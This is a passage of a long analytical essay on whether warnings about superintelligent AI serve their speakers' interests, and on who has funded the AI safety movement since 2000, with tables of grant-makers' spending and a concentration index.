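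This is good evidence that the hope reached people who control money, but much weaker evidence that it affected how they spent it. Federal spending on nanotechnology had already risen from about $464 million in 2001 to about $863 million in 2003, before the bill became law, and ordinary promises of better chips and medicines could explain the rise. That spending was also for nanotechnology, not AI. Google's support for the university shows that rich people liked Kurzweil's ideas, but the money went to a school, not to AI laboratories.

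Grand promises have also cost AI researchers money. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what its pioneers predicted, and British funding collapsed. Funding slumped again in the late 1980s. Researchers who remembered those years had a financial reason to avoid talk of superhuman machines, which may be partly why Geraci heard so little of it at Carnegie Mellon. His thesis probably fits AI companies in 2026 better than it fitted university laboratories in 2010, because investors now pay enormous sums for the prospect of machines that can do everything.

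Geraci was describing what a belief does for a field, and he did not accuse anyone of lying. He credits Moravec, Kurzweil and similar writers with "intellectual honesty" about their spiritual aims.

### Doom as advertising

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar argument about warnings. In a passage quoted by Religion News Service, they call talk of danger "a splashy way to hype" AI's power. They say such talk helps Elon Musk and Sam Altman attract investment and helps Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, fund a research centre. "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster," they write. The science writer Adam Becker likewise argues that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as people who expect it to solve every problem.

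According to this argument, a company can gain by warning that its own machines are dangerous, because a machine able to end the world must be extraordinarily powerful, and investors and customers will pay for power.

However, the warnings are much older than the products. Good wrote about extermination in 1959, when nobody had a superhuman machine to sell. Companies also rarely attract customers by telling them that the product may kill them. A frightening message can sell something only if reassurance comes with it. If the warnings are advertising, we would expect companies to say that AI is powerful and dangerous in careless hands, but safe in their own.

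The essays of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fit this fairly well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opens with the diseases AI could help to cure. Amodei says that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small" and that well-directed AI systems will be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is frustrated that Amodei feels obliged to open this way and that he asserts the good outcome without arguing for it.

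Amodei also says openly that caution brings rewards. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and he has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. He argues that this pushes other companies to copy the practice. That may be true, but the same effect gives commercial value to Anthropic's reputation for worrying about AI.

MIRI's warning is a poor advertisement, because a company that accepted it would have nothing to sell. Bourgon may well want donations, but he is hardly promoting AI research when his organisation wants all of it to stop. Jacob Coxon also had no Anthropic shares to promote when he denounced the company. Bender and Hanna's slogan describes some executives well, but it is wrong about many of the people who give the loudest warnings.

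### Rules that shut out rivals

Critics also accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Safety rules require tests, auditors and lawyers. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for these more easily than a start-up can, so strict rules may protect it from competition. On this view, executives talk about doom to frighten lawmakers into writing such rules.

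In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. In November he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and "embedded evaluators", inspectors with roughly an employee's access. He also wanted limits on how fast companies can use AI to improve AI, and on the overall pace of development. By then a White House accord had advocated steps similar to those Anthropic had taken on embedded evaluators, so the company seems to have some influence over the rules.

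His support for export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, is the part of his plan that most plainly handicaps competitors. His stated reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The controls have both effects, so his support for them alone doesn't show which one he cares about.

Other details fit the theory less well. California's SB 53, a safety law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves out nearly every start-up. Amodei's proposed speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to develop better ones, which would arguably hurt the company with the best models the most.

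Much of the AI industry's political money is spent opposing strict rules, which most of the leading companies should want if the rules helped them. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who favour strict AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up political funds of its own. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation.

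Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups, so the capture theory would predict its opposition to strict rules, but not Meta's or Brockman's. Meta and Brockman may dislike only the particular rules proposed, but a simpler explanation is that most large AI companies expect regulation to cost them more than it would cost their rivals.

Altman joined Amodei in warning about AI in September 2026, while the president of Altman's company was helping to fund the campaign against regulation. This may be a sign of insincerity. Altman and the president may simply disagree, but what a company's leaders fund is usually better evidence of its intentions than what one of them says in an interview.

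### What the warnings cost in 2026

Warning about AI won little favor with the American government in September. According to Forlini, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous". Donald Trump quickly rejected the international slowdown that AI executives had been discussing. Forlini reports that the administration feared losing ground to China and thought slower AI development might bring down the stock market.

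These attacks are evidence against the idea that talk of doom dependably brings power. They don't prove that the people giving the warnings were sincere, since people who warn out of self-interest can misjudge their audience. The executives may also have been more concerned with the public's reaction than the president's. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and a company with a reputation for caution could profit from that fear. Still, Amodei published his second essay two months after the attacks began, when he could foresee some of the hostility it might bring.

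Less prominent people in the industry have also spoken up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown. But the statement is only mild evidence of sincerity, because they asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown, and signing alongside more than a thousand others carries little risk.

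In his second essay, Amodei also announced a delay that had already begun. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to align the model better and to secure its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

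The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded, thought the delay would do very little by itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he suspected this was a slight underestimate. Anthropic has stopped one training run, but its research continues. Lifland expected more from a second promise, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research on better ones. Gould and Bostock (2026) also estimated the effect of waiting periods in a LessWrong post, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

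| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | None |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months later and 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later |

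The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Few people on the cautious side thought Anthropic had offered enough. Olle Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day promise left him almost speechless. He compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 85, when the only safe option is to stop.

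How much the delay helps safety is a separate question from how much Anthropic loses by it. If research goes on almost as before, the company's progress may have slipped by only a few days, in which case it gained a reputation for restraint while giving up very little. The delay also made headlines, such as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* in Axios (Lotz, 2026). But a model that reaches customers six weeks late can also lose sales, and only Anthropic can estimate how many. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may well be the larger sacrifice.

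A company that wanted publicity might choose a six-week delay because it would look dramatic and do little harm to its business. So might a company that was really worried but also afraid of falling behind, since six weeks is short enough to keep it in the race. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of Amodei's motives. A year's delay would have been far harder to explain as advertising.

### What the critics stand to gain

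Doubt can be profitable too. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies spent heavily to persuade the public that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer, because doubt helped them avoid regulation. Oil companies later did the same with climate change, although Exxon's own scientists had projected global warming quite accurately. An AI company could have a similar reason to dismiss superintelligence as a fantasy, since lawmakers are unlikely to regulate something they think will never exist.

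When Mark Zuckerberg called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible" in 2017, he may have been sincere, but he also ran a company that had a good deal to lose if people thought software was dangerous. University researchers have a less obvious interest in being sceptical, because another round of broken promises could damage their field as earlier ones did. Most of them are not paid by a company to be sceptical, but lobbyists can still quote their sincere doubts.

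Hanson's remark about status also applies to the movement's critics. Bender, Hanna and Becker have published books attacking the hype around AI. When Bender and Hanna advise people to worry less about imaginary machines and more about the harm that AI already does, they make scholars who study that harm more important. The administration also has an interest in a rising stock market and an American lead over China.

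Anyone who distrusts every warning from a company that might profit from it has at least as much reason to distrust the campaign against regulation, which started with five times as much money as Anthropic gave to the other side. Applying that standard consistently leaves hardly anyone to trust, so it is more practical to ask which claims depend on trust at all.

### When a motive matters

Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the training delay. Outsiders cannot verify this, and he would have a reason to deny an incident if there had been one, so his motives matter a lot in judging the claim.

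A company's denial is much weaker evidence when the company has a strong reason to lie. Suppose, for illustration, that one delay in ten follows an incident, and that a company always denies an incident when there was none. If the company would lie about a real incident only 5% of the time, its denial cuts the chance that one occurred from 10% to about 0.6%. If it would lie 60% of the time, the denial cuts the chance only to about 6%. The evaluators Anthropic has begun working with could make such statements easier to trust, provided they are free to contradict the company.

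Readers can check Gould and Bostock's claim that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, so it does not rest on their word in the same way. They named the model they used and explained that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. Anyone who suspects them of wanting a longer pause can run the same model with the same wait and compare the results. The model may describe the world badly, but people can argue about its assumptions without knowing anything about Gould or Bostock. A suspected motive is a good reason to check such a claim carefully, but it is no longer relevant once someone has done so.

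A reader called Patrick made this point in reply to O'Neil, who had written that she believed in incentives and used them to predict what people would do. Patrick, who knew some of the Singularity Institute's staff, said that they lived modestly, published their finances and spent new money on hiring people instead of raising their own pay. He added that bad reasons for a belief don't settle whether it is true. If cranks sent him proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem, that would not be evidence for or against it.

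Many claims about superintelligence rest partly on argument and partly on trust in the expert making them. Listeners can examine each step of an argument like Good's for the intelligence explosion, but when an expert says that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and doesn't explain the figure, they can only decide how far to trust the expert. *Strange Stability* cites a naval officer's observation that nuclear experts became influential because states rarely use nuclear weapons, which left policymakers dependent on speculative forecasts. Nobody has seen a superintelligence either, so the public has to rely on experts' judgement more than it does with ordinary technologies, and it has good reason to ask who pays them.

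Some objections to the movement's influence don't depend on its members' motives. In *EA Safety*, the writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) says he has friends throughout what he calls the "EA formation", which covers effective altruists, rationalists, AI safety researchers and parts of the AI industry. He considers them at least as honest as himself and thinks their stated aims are mostly good. He objects that they put careful numbers on their uncertainty within a model but seldom doubt the model itself, and that people with this habit now have great influence over how everyone else thinks about AI. If he is right, their power needs limits even if they are all sincere.

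## Who has paid for the movement since 2000

A few enthusiasts funded the Singularity Institute when it began in 2000. Funding for the wider field of AI safety is expected to total well over a billion dollars in 2026, about half of it through a grant-maker funded mainly by one couple. The early donors supported an institute with the singularity in its name, while most of today's grants go to AI safety researchers who have never called themselves singularitarians.

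### Early donors to the Singularity Institute

Brian and Sabine Atkins co-founded the institute with Yudkowsky and provided the money to start it. According to Timelines Wiki, it began accepting donations in April 2001, after it became tax-exempt. For most of its first decade, it operated on a few hundred thousand dollars a year or less. In November 2009, an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, found that a former contractor had stolen $118,803. The institute recovered part of the money through legal action and made her its chief compliance officer.

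Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became the institute's most important backer. Between December 2005 and February 2006 he matched donations up to $100,000, and he joined the advisory board shortly before the drive ended. Campos and Schiff call him the institute's lead donor in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter on the field's funding. MIRI's list of its largest donors shows about $1.6 million in total from the Thiel Foundation.

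Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype, followed five years later. Over the winter of 2010–11, he and Edwin Evans matched gifts to the institute up to $125,000. If ordinary supporters gave the full amount, the two men supplied half of the $250,000 raised. At least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first encountered it through Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* story, according to later surveys.

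In May and June 2011, Tallinn corresponded about the institute with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei joined an early phone call. All three became central to the field's finances. Tallinn is still one of its largest donors, Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, and Amodei runs Anthropic.

Jeffrey Epstein gave money to transhumanists in the same period. The New York Times reported in July 2019 that one of his charities gave $20,000 in 2011 to the World Transhumanist Association, which now calls itself Humanity+. Epstein had pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to sex offences involving a minor. The newspaper also reported, citing Ben Goertzel's résumé, that Epstein's foundation paid $100,000 towards the salary of Goertzel, then the group's vice-chairman. These gifts are much smaller than the roughly $9 million that Harvard University found it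 had accepted from Epstein, and neither is evidence that he shaped what transhumanists believed.

### Cryptocurrency fortunes and Open Philanthropy

Several of MIRI's largest gifts have come from people who got rich on cryptocurrency. In early 2014 Jed McCaleb, who created the Ripple payment network, gave it $500,000 worth of Ripple's currency. MIRI's 2017 fundraiser raised more than $2.5 million from over 300 donors, with about 30% coming from a single gift of $763,970 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The next year a similar number of donors, 348, gave $951,817. The total fell by more than 60% because cryptocurrency prices had collapsed and the largest gifts were not repeated.

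Open Philanthropy gave MIRI steadier funding, despite doubts about its technical approach. It granted $500,000 in August 2016, $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, about $2.1 million over two years in February 2019 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. The last grant included about $1.5 million from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. The four grants total about $14 million. In May 2021 MIRI announced a larger single gift of about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency from an anonymous supporter. That was more than twice the $6.8 million or so that MIRI had expected to spend in 2020.

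MIRI was never a large part of Open Philanthropy's plans. According to Campos and Schiff, the foundation had made $330 million in grants to reduce extreme risks from AI by 2023, and about 4% of that went to MIRI. The foundation had given OpenAI $30 million, more than twice as much.

Campos and Schiff see 2015 as the year the field's funding changed, because it began to attract donors with no strong connection to MIRI. That January Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. By July FLI had awarded about $7 million in grants to 37 research projects, mostly at universities, with Open Philanthropy adding more than $1 million. In December Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to the new OpenAI, then a nonprofit. OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million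 in donations, less than $45 million of it from Musk.

It is hard to total what donors have spent because some reported sums are pledges or paper valuations. In 2021 Buterin gave FLI a huge amount of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency that its promoters had sent him unasked. FLI valued the gift at about $665 million, but it would have been hard to sell that much of the coin without driving down its price.

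Estimates of the movement's wealth depend heavily on whether they include that one gift. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of warnings about AI, has traced the money behind hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that a small circle of donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, had together given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI. In a post reproduced on *Test Information Space*, a collection of online links, she explained that her earlier totals of $500 million and $883 million had left out FLI's $665 million. Including it raises them to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, so the gift, made in a volatile coin, accounts for more than half of the lower total. FLI made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, though it also funds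 its own campaigns.

### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, the field seemed about to have a second funder as large as Open Philanthropy. Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which said it would give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps up to $1 billion. AI was its best-known interest, but it also paid for work on pandemics and other risks to the long-run future. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments. By comparison, Open Philanthropy took about seven years to make $330 million in AI grants.

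The fund's whole staff resigned on 10 November 2022, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees never received their money. Others worried that they would have to return money they had already spent, because prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had taken billions of dollars from FTX's customers. A jury convicted him in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

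FTX's administrators then tried to recover the gifts. Effective Ventures, the charity which then housed 80,000 Hours and other effective altruist projects, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The administrators also asked a court to make the Center for AI Safety account for $6.5 million. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and the administrators sold that stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay customers.

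### Public and university money

Governments paid for some early discussion of transhumanist ideas but little of the movement itself. In December 2001 the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce held a workshop that led to *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report of more than 400 pages edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge. It argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science would merge, and that the country should make combining them a research priority. The report could make singularitarian ideas look respectable, but the agencies were funding meetings and a book, not the work of singularitarians such as Yudkowsky.

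The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford is the clearest case of university support. It began in 2005 within a university school that the computing writer James Martin had endowed. Later funders included the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. FLI's 2015 grants included $1.5 million for an AI centre that the Oxford institute ran jointly with Cambridge. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended giving the Oxford institute up to about £13.3 million over three years, much of it conditional on successful hiring, so the institute came to rely on the same donors as the rest of the movement.

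The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 despite having a rich donor. The institute said that Oxford's philosophy faculty had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020. A foundation can offer a university centre millions of pounds, but the university decides whether the centre may accept the money or use it to hire anybody.

Public money for AI safety has grown since ChatGPT made the subject familiar. In 2023 the National Science Foundation started a $20 million research programme on safe AI in partnership with Open Philanthropy, and the British government committed £100 million to a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Such programmes often combine public and private money. The institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million, has backing from charities, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

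### Where Coefficient Giving's money went in 2025

By 2025 the largest funder was Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, takes Coefficient's grants as evidence that effective altruists have drifted away from helping the poor. Citing the EA grants database, it says that of Coefficient's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants, nearly $490 million (about 58%) went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly to AI safety, and about $150 million (about 18%) went to global health and development.

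Coefficient's published grants broadly support the AI figure. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to the field's donors, totals the grants from two of Coefficient's funds. In 2025, the fund for preparing for powerful AI made 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the fund for global catastrophic risks more generally made 43 worth $85.0 million. The total is $409.3 million, or about 84% of Jacobin's $490 million. Coefficient also pays for work against pandemics, which could plausibly account for the rest.

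The $840 million total is less reliable, since Coefficient's chief executive said the company directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025. At least $160 million is missing from the database, and the shares depend on where that money went. If the full total was exactly $1 billion, long-term risks received between 49% and 65%, and global health between 15% and 31%. Even if all the missing money went to global health, the case least favourable to Jacobin's argument, Coefficient still spent considerably more on long-term risks.

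Some of the missing money is certainly for AI. Coefficient said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, which is more than the total listed for its AI fund that year. Its public lists also omit several large grants from 2026, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million to Redwood Research.

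The balance is very different in 2026. Coefficient is allocating about $1 billion to catastrophic risks. In July it announced that it would also give $1 billion to charities that GiveWell recommends, most of which work on health in poor countries. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) then announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main recommendations in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. Jacobin published its article four months after the first announcement and a week before the second. Its figures describe 2025 reasonably well, but the word "increasingly" in its title doesn't fit Coefficient's global health funding since then.

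Under a recent arrangement, some of the same money can serve both causes. When Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, they now by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. According to Manifund, Coefficient thinks it may invest several hundred million dollars this way by the end of 2027.

### The size of the field and each funder's share

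The most recent estimates of what each charitable funder spends come from the bulletin of Manifund, which runs a website for funding AI safety projects. The table shows these estimates as shares of the total. The 2026 figures are expectations as of 1 November.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | 2026 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
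| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
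| Four smaller funders | 7 | 1.3% | 33 | 1.8% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

The 2026 total is probably too high. Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, and Macroscopic's "up to" $100 million includes animal welfare. Longview has removed the web page where it stated its $200 million target. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. The total also counts some money twice, since Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants of its own.

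Still, giving has clearly grown fast. *Announcing Trace*, Manifund's launch post for a database of past grants, counted $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in August 2026, and the total reached $3.5 billion by November as more records were added. If the estimates for 2026 are roughly right, the field will receive about half as much this year as Trace has recorded for the field's whole history. Trace also has weaknesses. According to Manifund's *Trace* page, an AI assigned most of the cause labels, and some entries are best guesses for funders that don't publish their grants.

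### How few people pay for it

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. If four funders each provide 25% of the money, the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one provides 97% and the other three provide 1% each, it is 97² + 3 × 1² = 9,412. If a single funder provides everything, it is 10,000. Squaring makes large shares count far more than small ones, so a few extra small donors hardly change the result.

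For 2025 the calculation is

72.2² + 10.6² + 6.2² + 5.3² + 2.6² + 1.8² + … ≈ 5,400.

The same sum for 2026 is about 3,300. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and AI safety funding is far above that in both years. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same score, which is a little under two for 2025 and about three for 2026. If a hypothetical $200 million of Coefficient's 2026 money went to pandemics and other risks, the index would fall only to about 2,800.

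These calculations count grant-makers rather than their donors. Cari Tuna and Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz is also giving $29.0 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Tallinn, who used to fund it alone, is giving $34.1 million. Moskovitz also promised about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new system for distributing grants, and Tallinn promised it $10 million. If all of Coefficient's money is counted as the couple's, and these other gifts are counted under the men who made them, the 2026 index rises from about 3,300 to 3,500.

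Other funders combine money from many people, so treating each as a single donor overstates concentration. Astralis says it has well over a dozen donors, none dominant, and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Longview mostly advises rich people on where to give. But splitting these funds into separate donors would barely lower the index, because Coefficient's share alone contributes about 2,900 of the 3,300 points.

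For someone who needs a grant, the amount available from funders other than Coefficient may matter more than the index. A researcher whom Coefficient turned down in 2025 could apply to funders with about $157 million between them. In 2026 that figure may be about $850 million, although many of these funders don't accept applications. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the largest funders had been in the field for a long time. Since then Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has committed €50 million over three to seven years.

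The source of small grants to individuals has meanwhile changed. The Long-Term Future Fund, which effective altruists had run since 2017, used to give $5 million to $6 million a year. It gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. BlueDot Impact, which gave away almost nothing before 2026, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November. Coefficient, the largest funder, gave BlueDot $25.6 million in general support in 2025, so even this apparently independent source depends partly on Coefficient.

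Separate donors protect the field less if their fortunes rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties the next wave of donations to the AI companies' IPOs.

### What AI companies spend

Charitable funders gave $566 million to AI safety in 2025. In the same year, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made more than $400 billion of capital investments, over 700 times as much, mostly in data centres and their equipment.

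Jacobin cites Anthropic's stock market listing, at a value of around $1.5 trillion, as evidence that hardly any problem has ever been less neglected. But investors are buying part of a company that sells AI, which will spend some of its earnings on safety research and much more on building stronger models. All the charitable money expected in 2026 would equal about 0.12% of Anthropic's value.

The comparison with capital spending exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, since many of those data centres also run ordinary websites and business software. It also leaves out the safety researchers AI companies employ, whose cost outsiders can only guess. Even if the companies had spent $3 billion on them in 2025, more than five times what the charitable funders gave, safety work from both sources would have cost less than 1% of what the four companies invested.

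## How grants shape what a movement says and does

Funders can change which views are common in a field even if nobody takes a bribe, lies or changes their mind. In an invented example, 100 equally good researchers apply for grants, and half of them think AI could cause a catastrophe. A funder who shares that fear supports 40% of the worried applicants and 10% of the others, which makes 20 worried researchers and 5 sceptics. Four in five of the researchers who can now work full time share the funder's view, compared with half of those who applied.

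Applicants may adjust their proposals to suit a funder, and critics may keep quiet for fear of losing a grant. Activists who take salaries have careers to protect, especially if only one funder is likely to pay them. A confident promise about the future can also attract the money that helps bring that future about.

### What sociologists have found

Resource mobilisation theory starts from the observation that grievances are common, while money, time and organisation are scarce. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, who set out the theory in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), argued that a movement's growth depends on the resources it can gather, often from "conscience" supporters who don't expect to benefit themselves. Paid staff can then run an organisation with hardly any active members, but they have to keep the donors happy. Future generations are an extreme case of people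 who depend on such supporters, because they can't fund an organisation such as MIRI or object to how it spends its money.

In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied foundation funding of the American civil rights movement. Most of the money arrived after black Americans had built the protest movement, and it went mainly to professional and moderate organisations. It strengthened the parts of the movement that foundations found easiest to work with, an effect sociologists call channelling.

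The sociology of expectations, which Mads Borup and colleagues reviewed in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), is the study of promises about technology. When engineers say that a technology is coming, investors may fund it and rivals may join in for fear of being left behind, until the forecast becomes a target. Moore's law is a standard example. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chip companies later planned their work around that prediction. But money can't make an impossible technology work, and plenty of promises have attracted investment and failed.

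### Choosing without a yardstick

AI safety funders have unusual freedom to follow their own opinions, because nobody can measure whether a grant made extinction less likely. Campos and Schiff point out that environmental funders can check water quality or carbon emissions. AI safety funders must rely on indirect signs of success, which they choose based on their own theory of what will happen. The field also began before universities offered qualifications in it, so funders often backed people without the usual credentials. Without measurable results or credentials to guide them, grant-makers will tend to trust people they know and people who reason as they do.

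*EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, a 2023 forum post by critics inside effective altruism, says that grant-makers have very similar backgrounds and opinions and fund few, if any, deep critiques. Both observations may be accurate, but the number of funded critiques proves little unless we also know how many people applied to write one and how good their proposals were. Funders could help answer this by letting outsiders score a sample of old applications, including rejected ones, without telling them who wrote each one or which were funded.

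It is even harder to show that applicants adapt their proposals to suit funders, since an adapted proposal looks just like a sincere one. Some university groups that used to promote effective altruism now present themselves as AI safety groups, and 80,000 Hours has made AI its main focus. They may have made these changes to get grants, because they noticed how fast AI was improving, or for both reasons.

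### The reception of "Democratising Risk"

The best-known account of critics under pressure comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk. Their 2021 paper, "Democratising Risk", was about what they called the field's "techno-utopian approach". They argued that this approach mixed particular moral values into its analysis of danger, and that its conclusions could seem to increase the risk of catastrophe when viewed from another moral standpoint. They also thought it too readily dismissed the option of stopping dangerous technologies.

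In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) described what it took to publish her paper with Kemp. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because Cremer and Kemp expected them to disagree. The two lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Senior scholars told them privately that they might lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy if they criticised central figures. Some people tried to stop the paper, largely because they feared offending funders. Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

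Several funders promptly replied that they were not. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, offered to help pay for deep criticism of the movement's ideas. A commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had given the warning did not speak for the organization. The head of EA Funds, a group of grant-making funds, said the group was interested in funding critiques. Some readers thought the paper was too broad and poorly argued, and one blamed this for much of the hostility.

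The funders may have been sincere, but fear can silence people even when it is mistaken. A researcher who sees only a 5% chance that a paper will end their career may still decide not to write it. Cremer and Kemp's account is good evidence that some senior people had this fear, since they acted on it. It doesn't show how common the fear was, and it comes from one side of a painful argument. As critics sometimes point out, a chilling effect that works leaves few examples, so a lack of examples can't count for or against them. An anonymous survey asking researchers what they had decided not to publish would be more informative.

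Readers of Cremer's post also argued about what funders owe their critics. A funder is right to stop paying someone for consistently bad arguments, but because it holds the view they criticize, it may mistake an unwelcome argument for a bad one. A commenter objected that an animal rights foundation can surely prefer applicants who care about animals. The reply was that a foundation that keeps reviewing its grantees may gradually come to expect agreement with all its later conclusions as well as that one commitment.

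### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, announced that it would stop funding several smaller causes it had supported on Open Philanthropy's advice. These causes made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. Neither organisation published a full list, so a few months later a forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, asked affected groups to come forward.

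| Group | Work | Position in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | Research on the welfare of wild animals | The Navigation Fund, another foundation, was filling the gap through 2026 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | Stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter | Open Philanthropy had supplied 80–90% of its money; the Navigation Fund promised to fill the gap through 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities | Research on insects, shrimp, wild animals and digital minds | Insect work had funding through 2026; much of the rest had no long-term support |
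| Arthropoda Foundation | Grants to scientists who study insect sentience | It had replaced only part of the money |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Running LessWrong | Its head, Oliver Habryka, said Good Ventures had cut it off |

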